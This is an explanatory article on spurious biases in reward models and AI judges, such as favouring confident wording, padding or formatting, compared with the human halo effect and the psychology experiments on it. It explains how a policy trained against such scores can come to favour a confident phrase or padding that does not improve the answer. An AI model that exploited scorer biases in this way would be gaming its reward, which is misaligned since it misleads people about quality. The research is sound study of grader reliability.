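# The halo effect and spurious bias in reward models and AI graders

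## Reward models, AI judges and irrelevant features

The halo effect is people's tendency to let one attribute, such as a person's looks, affect their ratings of unrelated qualities. A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each chatbot response a single score, which developers use to train the chatbot. An AI judge is a general language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. Researchers have found both giving higher marks to responses for their length, confident wording or formatting. People who work with AI judges have noticed the resemblance to the halo effect. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI judges mark one criterion at a time in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, following earlier advice that this avoids the halo errors known from human rating.

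*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one phrase. One answer read "The answer is X" and the other read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". On school maths questions where X was wrong, the reward model that then led RewardBench2, a standard test of such models, scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases, though the hedge should if anything have helped. The same model scored a hedged right answer above a plainly stated wrong one 26.5% of the time. Across all five models and four sets of questions, hedging the right answer lowered its rate of beating a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. In one of the exceptions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one 62.6% of the time on a set of general questions.

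Psychologists have written since 1920 about the kind of mistake an interviewer makes by marking a candidate down for a hesitant manner. It is less clear whether their findings help predict when a reward model or an AI judge will do the same, because a trained scorer might give the same scores for a different reason. For instance, confident responses may have happened to be better in its training data.

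### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers use reward models when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then have annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself usually a language model, with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, the score.

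The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the annotator picks A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. When A leads by one point and the annotator picks A, the fitting procedure widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, it narrows the gap with an adjustment nearly three times as strong, because the model had given that choice a probability of only 27%.

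The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change any predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

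The data also do not record the annotator's reasons. An annotator may choose the longer of two responses because it covers more ground or because its length is impressive, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that people label preferences under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

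The policy is the model that developers train against the scores. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the score is only a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Training then aims to maximise the average score minus β times the drift, where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

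Lamparth and colleagues use the exact solution to this objective in their analysis. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and differ only in a confident phrase that adds one point to the reward, the confident version ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the arithmetic shows why a small, steady bonus for an irrelevant phrase can matter a good deal.

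### How an AI judge differs

Developers can create an AI judge by prompting an existing language model, without fitting it to a set of comparisons. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this prompt, the judge compares two responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, writes a short explanation, and then names a winner or declares a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, which is in tension with the instruction to give credit for detail.

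Other set-ups are common. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judges that see one response from judges that see several, and verdicts given as a score, a ranking or a selection. The prompt may contain a detailed rubric. Some developers average the scores for separate aspects into an overall mark, while others ask the judge for the overall mark directly. Rao and Callison-Burch note that such verdicts now serve as training rewards as well as benchmark results, so a policy can learn from an AI judge much as it learns from a reward model.

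Reward models and AI judges can receive different inputs, which matters when comparing them with human raters. A reward model typically scores each response alone, whereas a judge that compares two responses can also react to their order or labels. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine kinds of bias test on AI judges. They left out reward models because five of the nine depend on order or labels.

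The other difference is how much outsiders can learn about the source of a bias. If a reward model's comparisons are public, anyone can count how often the longer response won. The training data of the leading language models are not public, and Lukassen and colleagues say they therefore cannot trace differences between judges to their training. A judge's training text presumably includes many reviews, references and school reports written by people, so the judge could have picked up human rating habits by imitation. It may equally have been trained as a policy itself, and have acquired its preferences from the reward model used in that training.

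### What makes a feature irrelevant

These effects count as bias only if the feature is irrelevant to the quality being judged. A feature of a response, or of its author, is irrelevant to a quality if changing it makes no difference to that quality when everything that does affect the quality is held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues give a statistical version, in which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and all the other features, does not depend on it. They define this relative to a particular collection of responses and regard it as a cautious substitute for a causal claim that preference data alone cannot settle.

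The direct test for the effect of an irrelevant feature is to change only that feature and see whether the score changes. The size of the change is the cue effect. An AI judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that repetition alone produces.

Under the definition, a feature is irrelevant to a particular quality, so it can be irrelevant to accuracy but still affect readability. Length is a difficult case. Someone who asks for a detailed guide to rewiring a lamp wants all the steps, and including them makes the answer longer. A scorer that gives credit for this length is working correctly, because the length comes from added content. Padding, which adds length without adding content, can be irrelevant.

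An AI judge can reliably pick out the more complete response and still favour padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested completeness and length separately on five judges. In one set of pairs, the shorter response was a truncated copy that had lost content, and all five judges picked the complete response in 88% to 100% of pairs. In the other set, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges differed on these pairs: the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

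A tie seems the right standard for accuracy but not for overall helpfulness, since padding wastes the reader's time. Fein and colleagues largely avoid this dispute by measuring how often a right answer to a maths problem beat a wrong one, first with a right answer of about 170 words and then with a wordier version of about 480. A right answer should not lose to a wrong one because of its length. With the wordier version, the right answer's success rate rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for an older reward model, but fell by between 7.5 and 25 points for the four newer models.

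AI judges have changed in a similar way. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and that five judges from 2026 punished it, although the prompt told all of them to ignore length. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge and the test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a bias of 0.547 towards a fixed padding text in a small model and about 0.13 in stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but notes that it used only one rubric and one measure of length. A simple preference for long answers therefore does not explain these results well.

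Hedging is harder to classify than padding because it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, but it does affect whether the response is honest about what its author knows. Fein and colleagues propose that a scorer able to do the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. On this view, a scorer should penalize hedging only when the answer is right, and it is biased if it penalizes hedging regardless.

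Their data contain examples of both behaviours. On the maths questions, the four newer reward models scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked that answer correctly without the hedge. On the general questions mentioned earlier, the Allen Institute model favoured the direct version 84.6% of the time where it had ranked the right answer correctly, but only 23.5% of the time where it had not. Its scores in that setting look less like a uniform penalty on hedging and more like a response based on the information it had about the answer.

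People who know a subject often speak about it more confidently, so a listener who cannot check a claim has some reason to consider how confident the speaker sounds. Tone is then evidence of accuracy, but it still counts as irrelevant to accuracy under the definition above, because a more confident tone doesn't make the same answer more correct. A scorer can therefore show a cue effect while making a sensible guess.

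Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence even when it carries no information about the answer. They took identical responses and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models favoured the high-confidence copy, both for responses that annotators had originally preferred and for ones they had rejected.

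Human ratings can help to show that a feature is irrelevant if adding it barely changes them, but a large change does not prove that the feature matters. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that people's quality ratings stayed within 0.3 points when an otherwise identical answer carried an added marker, such as a claim that most people preferred it. That is decent evidence that the marker does not matter. In Soumik's smaller check on formatting, two annotators preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Had the annotators agreed with the judges, the result would have been ambiguous, because the formatting might have made the text easier to read or the annotators might have made a halo error of their own.

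### What the halo effect would have to predict

A scorer that favours confident answers is equally consistent with the halo effect and with a learned shortcut, in which the scorer gives weight to a feature because it accompanied better responses in the training data. Finding such a scorer therefore does not help to choose between the two explanations. The halo effect is useful for predicting the bias only if researchers can use studies of human raters to predict which features will move which scores, or in which direction, and if the learned-shortcut explanation leads to a different prediction.

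Some reward models penalize long answers. Fein and colleagues note that developers trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and suggest that such efforts can go too far. A learned shortcut should change with the training data, so this reversal fits that explanation. A halo effect could also explain it if wordiness makes a bad impression, but it could just as easily explain a preference for long answers if wordiness makes a good one. The reversal therefore supports the halo explanation only if experiments on people had already established which impression wordiness makes.

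Psychologists have looked for the halo effect by checking whether an unrelated attribute shifts a rating, and whether ratings of separate qualities correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do. A reward model that gives a single score can show only the first effect, while an AI judge that scores accuracy, clarity and tone separately can show both.

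## What experiments on human raters found

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a study of how army officers rated their men. The officers gave separate marks for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reproduces the figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. This judge's marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of marks have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

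Thorndike called correlations like these "too high and too even". They were too high because a strong build is poor evidence of intelligence, so a judge who considered the two separately should have given marks with a correlation much nearer to zero. They were too even because some qualities are surely more closely related than others. Intelligence should be more closely related to leadership than to physique, yet in the judge's marks the difference was only slight. Across three other raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Eight judges also marked the cadets on general ability as officers and on flying ability, a much more specialised skill, and these marks correlated at 0.67 on average.

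Thorndike concluded that raters thought of each man as rather good or rather inferior overall and let this feeling influence every mark. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020) traces the idea to 1907, when Wells noticed that ratings of writers' separate literary qualities tended to follow their general merit.

However, Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets' qualities, so nobody can work out how much of the correlation between their ratings reflected a real link between those qualities. Healthier or better-schooled cadets might really have been both fitter and quicker-witted. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this objection to correlational studies in general and added another. A college football player may like hearty men and admire a brawny build, while a drama student may like witty men and admire a lean, ascetic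 look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters will give higher marks for looks to the men they like, even though neither judgement has affected the other.

### The warm and the cold instructor

An experiment can avoid both problems by changing the rater's impression of a person while keeping the rated qualities the same. Early experiments used photographs. Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) showed 60 students pictures of an attractive, an average-looking and an unattractive person and asked about 27 personality traits. The students thought the attractive people had more desirable personalities and would have happier marriages and better jobs, but would be worse parents.

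Nisbett and Wilson objected that the raters in such experiments had little to go on except the photograph, so they had to guess, and their guesses showed only that people expect good-looking people to have other good qualities. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether an overall impression also changes ratings of things the rater can clearly see and hear.

In one experiment, 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, welcomed discussion in class and set papers that his students seemed to enjoy. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly. In that version, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like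 him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm film and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm film found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold film found them irritating. About half of the warm-film group liked his accent, and an overwhelming majority of the cold-film group found it irritating.

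To check whether he had simply smiled more in the warm film, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two. With so few students, this check could have missed a slight difference, but probably not one as large as the difference with the sound on. The silent films could not test his accent, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that he might have spoken less harshly in the warm role, so the result for his accent is less certain than the rest.

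The appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, so a student who dislikes an instructor may really find his accent more irritating and rate it honestly. The experiment therefore does not show that a bad impression would make a rater misjudge a matter of fact, such as whether an answer is correct. It also changed the students' whole impression of the instructor, whereas the reward model tests described earlier changed a single phrase or the length of a response.

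Abikoff, Courtney, Pelham and Koplewicz (1993) came closer to testing for factual errors. They showed schoolteachers videotapes of child actors and asked how often each child behaved hyperactively. The teachers were accurate about actors who portrayed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but they overrated hyperactivity in actors who portrayed oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of defiance and hostility. They made this error even though they had watched the behaviour they were rating and did not have to guess at it from a general impression.

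### Whether raters notice, and whether a warning helps

Nisbett and Wilson also asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had made no difference, and the rest were about evenly split over whether it had raised or lowered their ratings.

Another 56 students answered the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold film said that all three had made them like him less. Roughly the opposite had happened, since the experimenters had changed his likability and the other ratings had followed. Nisbett and Wilson allow that these students could have been partly right, because his looks and accent might have been unattractive to begin with. But then the students who saw the warm film were wrong to report that the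 same attributes had had no effect on them.

In interviews afterwards, most students still denied that their overall opinion had influenced them, some heatedly. One student who had reported such an influence on the questionnaire explained that he had read the question backwards and meant that the accent made him dislike the man. The students were untroubled when the experimenters explained the effect to them. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that each student thought it applied only to the others.

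Warning people about the halo effect does not seem to prevent it. In *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (1981), Wetzel, Wilson and Kort found that people who had been told about the effect still showed it. More thorough training might work better than a warning.

### Essays with a photograph of the author

The closest parallel to grading is an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974), *Beauty Is Talent*. Sixty male undergraduates read an essay that they believed a female student had written. Half of them read a good essay and half a poor one. A third of each group also saw a photograph of an attractive woman as the author, a third saw one of an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. They marked the quality of the essay from 1 to 9, with these average results:

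| | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poor essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The photograph is a strictly irrelevant feature, because the essay's words were the same whichever photograph the reader saw. The cue effect, the difference in marks between the attractive and the unattractive author, was 0.8 points for the good essay and 2.5 points for the poor one, about three times as large. That ratio is rough, because only ten readers marked each combination of essay and photograph. The good essay's marks were well below the top of the scale, so a lack of room for higher marks does not explain its smaller gap.

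In a thesis, Hill (1974) summarised the experiment as showing that the more attractive the writer, the higher the mark. Most of the effect was a penalty for the unattractive author. Compared with the group that saw no photograph, an attractive author gained 0.1 points on the good essay and 0.5 on the poor one, while an unattractive author lost 0.7 and 2.0. A study that compared only the two photographs would have found the same gap and could easily have described it as a bonus for attractive authors.

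Nisbett and Wilson thought this experiment went further than the ones with photographs alone, since the readers had the whole essay and could have judged it on its merits. They did not regard it as a strict test of the halo effect, because Landy and Sigall varied one attribute rather than the overall impression, and measured opinions of a product rather than of another attribute. The broader definition used here covers both cases. The experiment is also more useful for comparison with AI scorers, because they mostly rate products.

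The same feature can push people's judgements in either direction, depending on how it bears on the case. Sigall and Ostrove (1975) asked people to sentence a woman for one of two invented crimes, each involving $2,200. When the crime was a burglary, which had nothing to do with her looks, the attractive defendant received a lighter sentence than the unattractive one. When the crime was charming a man into investing in a company that did not exist, the attractive defendant received no leniency and, if anything, a harsher sentence.

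### What triggers halo errors in essay marking

Several researchers have prepared two versions of an essay that differed in one aspect of the writing, then compared the marks for other aspects. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one experiment, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) gave raters a text with good grammar and spelling that did not cover the required content, and another with poor grammar and spelling that did. The raters gave the first text high marks for content and the second low ones, even when they used a rubric.

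Jansen and colleagues (2021) found that better spelling raised the marks for grammar, vocabulary, supporting arguments, task completion and the body of the essay, but not for its introduction and conclusion. Vögelin and colleagues (2020) varied the organisation of English learners' essays and found that better organisation raised the marks on every other criterion, especially in essays of low overall quality. Landy and Sigall also found a stronger effect for the poor essay, but they varied the writer's attractiveness rather than a feature of the text.

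Experiments that alter texts isolate a single cause, but they usually rely on only a few texts, so they cannot show which features most distort ordinary marking. Trüb and colleagues instead used 34 unaltered stories by Swiss-German sixth-graders who were learning English. Two hundred trainee primary teachers each marked four randomly chosen stories on nine five-point scales. Two experienced and intensively trained raters had already marked the same stories, and the researchers treated those marks as the true quality of each text.

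They then fitted a separate equation for each of the nine criteria, predicting the trainees' marks on that criterion from all nine expert marks. If a trainee judges punctuation on its own, only the expert mark for punctuation should help to predict the trainee's mark for it. Any weight on the expert mark for vocabulary is a sign of a halo error. Because each equation includes all nine criteria, it accounts for the tendency of children who spell well to have larger vocabularies. Comparing the ratings with an outside standard addresses the problem that Thorndike could not.

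Vocabulary and spelling were the main triggers of the halo effect, and each affected seven of the other eight criteria. With the other expert marks held fixed, a text one standard deviation better in vocabulary received marks 0.15 to 0.32 standard deviations higher on those seven. For spelling, the range was 0.13 to 0.28. Punctuation affected four criteria, by only 0.10 to 0.12. Three other criteria each affected one other criterion. For example, texts with better links between sentences got higher marks for correct grammar.

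The most striking results were for grammatical correctness, where trainee and expert marks had a correlation of 0.50. Much of this agreement apparently came from trainees marking qualities that tend to accompany good grammar. When the other criteria were included in the regression, the experts' mark for correctness had a weight of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant, while spelling had a weight of 0.27 and vocabulary 0.24. An AI scorer that relied on these other qualities could also agree well with experts on most texts, but it would misjudge a text with perfect grammar and terrible spelling.

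Trüb and colleagues report that other qualities also overrode the one being marked when trainees marked communicative effect and grammatical complexity. The evidence is better for communicative effect, where the experts' mark had a weight of 0.01 in the trainees' marks. For grammatical complexity the weight was 0.16, about three times its standard error, and it lost significance only after a strict correction for the large number of tests.

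Some of the apparent halo error may have other causes. The expert marks contain errors, and when the marks for one quality are imperfect, the equation shifts some of that quality's weight to related ones. The criteria also overlap. If a badly misspelled word makes a story hard to follow, the story deserves a lower mark for its effect on the reader. Most of the trainees (77%) had never marked an English text before, and all of them gave each story an overall mark before using the nine scales, which may have strengthened the influence of a general impression. But these objections do not explain the experiments in which researchers altered only the spelling, and those experiments also suggest a halo effect.

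### The order of the criteria

If one judgement influences the next, the order in which raters work through the criteria might affect their scores. Eye-tracking research gives some reason to expect this. Winke and Lim (2015) found that raters looked longest at content, in the leftmost column of the marking grid, and least at mechanics such as spelling, in the rightmost.

Kim tested how the order of marking criteria affected 11 newly trained raters in South Korea, who marked 30 English learners' essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. The raters saw one criterion at a time and could not change earlier marks. Each rater marked all the essays three times, at least a week apart, once with the criteria in the standard order, once in reverse and once in random order. The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random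 order. Kim concludes that random order reduced the halo effect, but the reduction was small. The marks for content and organisation remained highly correlated in all three conditions, at 0.86 to 0.90.

Four experienced instructors had marked the whole set of essays on one criterion, then waited at least a week and reshuffled the essays before starting on the next. The correlations between their scores on different criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged about 0.39, roughly half the new raters' average. *Procedures in employment psychology* had already recommended a similar method, in which judges rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the second. It is unclear from Kim's figures how much of the difference is due to the method, because the instructors also had years more experience. Still, judging by these figures, merely reordering the criteria seems to be a weak remedy,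 even when the rater sees only one at a time.

Lower correlations between criteria do not guarantee more accurate marks. Kim cites a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer (1989), who expected ratings with more halo to be less accurate but found only a weak relationship. Marks that follow a general impression may work quite well for ranking students by overall ability, but they are much less useful for showing a student with good ideas and poor grammar what to work on.

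### How well the attractiveness effect has held up

Many of the early attractiveness experiments used a few dozen students and a handful of photographs, so later reviews are a better guide to the size and reach of the effect. *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…* (Eagly et al., 1991) combined the results and confirmed that people attribute better qualities to attractive strangers. The effect was largest for social competence, smaller for intellectual competence, and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. This pattern is easier to explain if people have particular beliefs about which qualities accompany good looks, since a general good impression that raised every rating equally would not produce it.

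*Maxims or Myths of Beauty* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) reported 11 meta-analyses of research on attractiveness. It found that people judge attractive adults and children more positively than unattractive ones, even when they know them personally. However, acquaintances have seen how a person behaves, so some of their higher ratings could reflect real differences in confidence or social skill.

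A beauty filter rules out that possibility because it changes the picture but not the person. *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good* (Gulati and colleagues, 2024) had 2,748 participants rate faces with and without such a filter. The same people were rated more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter on. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.39 with both sociability and happiness ratings, 0.30 with intelligence and 0.20 with trustworthiness, so it was again more strongly related to sociability than to intelligence. Because participants had only a face to judge from, the study is a large, well-controlled demonstration of what Nisbett and Wilson considered the weaker form of the halo effect. The benefit also differed by gender, with filtered men rated more intelligent than filtered women.

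## Three explanations of the halo effect and what each predicts

Psychologists have used the term halo effect for two different findings. Landy and Sigall found that changing only the photograph that came with an essay changed the essay's marks, which is a cue effect. Thorndike found that officers' marks for different qualities agreed too closely, which is excess correlation.

A rater can show a cue effect without excess correlation between its marks, or excess correlation without a cue effect. Suppose a judge marks answers for accuracy and clarity, and a confident tone raises only the accuracy mark. Tone then has a cue effect, but it does not make the two marks rise and fall together. Another judge might ignore tone and length but adjust its accuracy mark to be closer to its clarity mark. Its marks would correlate too highly, but a test that changed only tone or length would show no effect.

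### Three chains of causes

Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance proposed in 1990 that halo errors can arise in three ways. The table applies their explanations to a rater marking a neatly laid-out answer about rewiring a lamp.

| Explanation | Chain of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | Everything the rater notices → overall impression → every mark | The neat layout helps to make the answer seem good, so the marks for clarity, accuracy and safety all go up |
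| Salient attribute | One striking attribute → marks for other qualities | The answer is strikingly clear, so the rater also gives it higher marks for accuracy and safety |
| Failure to tell qualities apart | The same evidence → several marks | The rater counts an easy-to-follow explanation as evidence of both clarity and accuracy |

*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) gives examples from exams. An examiner may form a general impression from a candidate's appearance or from a stereotype about age or gender. Legible handwriting or a strong voice may be striking enough to dominate the marks on other criteria. An examiner who is tired or does not know the guidelines well may fail to tell the criteria apart.

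The marking scheme can encourage each kind of error. Kim suggests that a general impression has more influence when raters give an overall mark first, as the trainee teachers did with the Swiss pupils' stories. One widely used scheme for learners' essays gives content 30 points out of 100 and mechanics only 5, which may make content more salient. If the scheme describes its criteria vaguely, a rater may credit sophisticated words under both vocabulary and language use.

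The explanations also predict different patterns in the marks. A general impression should move all the marks by a similar amount. If a salient attribute is responsible, hiding it should remove the error, even if the rater has other reasons to like the response. If the rater confuses vocabulary with language use, those two marks should be excessively correlated with each other, but not with the mark for the argument.

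Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) compared the three explanations in *Tests of Three Causal Models of Halo Rater Error*. They found that a general impression best accounted for the errors they observed, but suggested that the cause might vary with the circumstances. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of Three Causal Models of Halo Rater Error*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) then set up conditions designed to favour each explanation. The general impression influenced ratings even in the conditions designed to favour the other two. They concluded that halo error is a single phenomenon, which psychologists should define as the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities.

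That conclusion goes somewhat further than the result. The experiment suggests that raters find it hard to set a general impression aside, but a salient attribute could still add its own error in other settings. The experiment also may not have made any one attribute salient enough.

Solomonson and Lance's later study, *Examination of the Relationship Between True Halo and Halo Error in Performance Ratings* (1997), gave more support to the general-impression explanation. They found that a rater's general impression influenced ratings of different qualities about equally, although some of those qualities were much more closely related than others. They concluded that raters also used what they remembered of a person's behaviour, independently of the general impression.

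Other evidence fits a uniform impression less well. Good looks barely affected judgements of integrity in the review by Eagly and colleagues, and only some criteria influenced the other marks in the Swiss study. *Toward Understanding and Quantifying Halo in Students' Evaluation of Teaching* (Michela, 2022) describes an experiment in which either a man or a woman gave the same physics lecture. Students of both sexes rated the man's scientific knowledge more highly, but female students rated the woman's interpersonal skills more highly. Stereotypes about men and women can explain both results more easily than a single good or bad impression of the lecturer.

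A stereotype of this kind can produce what Nisbett and Wilson considered the weaker form of the halo effect, in which the rater believes that two qualities go together and guesses one from the other. A trained scorer has learned a similar shortcut if it relies on tone because confident responses were usually better in its training data.

The halo effect therefore makes distinctive predictions about AI scorers only if it involves a general impression, which raises all marks when it is good and lowers them when it is bad. The predictions below assume such an impression.

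### Separating true correlation from illusory correlation

Psychologists use "true halo" for the part of a correlation that comes from a real link between the qualities, and "illusory halo" for the part that the rater adds. Kim quotes a 1981 review by Cooper that described the halo effect as "putatively inflated correlations". "Putatively" is apt because researchers seldom know the true correlation.

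A simple calculation shows how much correlation an impression can add. Suppose accuracy and clarity are unrelated across a set of responses, and each has a variance of 1. The rater also forms an impression of each response, with a variance of 1 and no relation to either quality, and adds k times this impression to both marks:

mark for accuracy = accuracy + k × impression

mark for clarity = clarity + k × impression

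The two marks share only the impression, so their covariance is k². Each mark has a variance of 1 + k². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

correlation = k² / (1 + k²)

If the impression has half as much influence as the quality itself, k is 0.5 and the marks correlate at 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. If it has equal influence, k is 1 and they correlate at 0.5. The marks Thorndike's judge gave for intelligence and physique correlated at 0.51, so the impression alone could have produced that correlation only if it had about as much influence as the qualities themselves.

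In practice, the qualities may correlate and raters also make random errors. If ρ is the true correlation and e is the variance of the random error in each mark, the formula becomes:

correlation = (ρ + k²) / (1 + k² + e)

Suppose k and e are both 1. If the qualities are unrelated, the marks correlate at 1/3, or 0.33, which is too high. If the true correlation is 0.6, the marks correlate at 1.6/3, or 0.53, which is too low. The impression has the same influence in both cases, but random error more than offsets it when the true correlation is 0.6. Raising the true correlation from 0 to 0.6 therefore raises the correlation between the marks by only 0.2.

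This may explain the results of an experiment by Murphy and Reynolds (1988), *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* They asked people to rate sets of videotaped performances in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in the true correlations reliably changed the correlations between ratings, and people overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed these data and data from another study that had appeared to find a "negative" halo error, in which ratings are less correlated than the true qualities. Their results supported the idea that inaccurate ratings can produce this pattern even when raters have an ordinary halo error. An AI judge could therefore have a halo error even if its marks show no excess correlation, unless the test allows for random error in the marks.

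Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the true correlation. One is to compare ordinary raters' marks with experts' marks, but experts are expensive and may make halo errors themselves. Another is to have a different rater mark each quality, so that a rater's mark for one quality can't influence their mark for another. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015) studied the second method with six groups of raters and, according to Eckes and Jin, found some evidence that it reduces illusory halo.

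Separate raters can still share a bias. If neat handwriting impresses all of them, neat essays will get higher marks for every quality, and the marks will correlate even though each rater marked only one quality. The same problem arises when developers ask an AI judge about each quality in a separate prompt. Each prompt leaves out the judge's other marks, but the same model is still grading the same response.

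Eckes and Jin used a statistical method that needs no extra raters. It relies on some criteria being harder to do well on than others. A careful rater's marks should reflect these differences, while a rater who follows a general impression will tend to give similar marks on hard and easy criteria. Among 12 trained raters of German-language exam essays, the method identified three who may have made halo errors. However, it fitted the data no better than a standard model without a halo effect, so this is only tentative evidence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses a related method for AI judges, measuring the correlation that remains between their marks after a model accounts for essay quality.

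A very high correlation between one rater's marks for different qualities is not necessarily an error. *Rater Source Factors Represent Important Subcomponents of the Criterion Construct Space, Not Rater Bias* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) reports ratings of 520 managers, each rated by a supervisor, a peer, a subordinate and themselves. One person's ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.81 on average, while different people's ratings of the same quality correlated at only 0.18. Lance and his colleagues argued that this pattern, which looks like a huge halo effect, may instead arise because people in different positions have different but equally valid views of the same manager. That argument applies only partly to AI judges, because two judges marking the same response see the same text, though they could still apply different standards.

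Halo errors also vary with what people are rating. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) measured how consistent the errors were from one set of performances to another. They were moderately stable when raters saw the same performances again. But the stability coefficient, which would be 1 for perfectly consistent errors, averaged only 0.20 when the people being rated behaved differently and 0.18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. A test of an AI judge on one set of responses may likewise be a poor guide to how it will mark others.

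Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because true halo was so hard to separate from illusory halo and the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. Their objection applies less to experiments that change only one feature, since the true qualities then stay the same.

### Six predictions for an AI scorer

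If an AI scorer has something like a general impression, research on people suggests six predictions. The table compares them with what we would expect if the scorer had learned a shortcut.

| Test | General impression | Learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change only an irrelevant feature | The score changes | The score changes if the feature went with better or worse responses in training |
| 2. Make the quality harder to check | The feature has more effect | The feature has more effect |
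| 3. Compare marks for different qualities | All the marks correlate too highly | Some marks may correlate too highly and others too weakly |
| 4. Score each quality separately | The excess correlation falls | The feature still affects each mark |
| 5. Add an irrelevant feature that people like | The score rises | The score rises or falls, depending on the training data |
| 6. Ask for reasons, or give a warning | The scorer does not report the influence, and the warning has little effect | No firm prediction |

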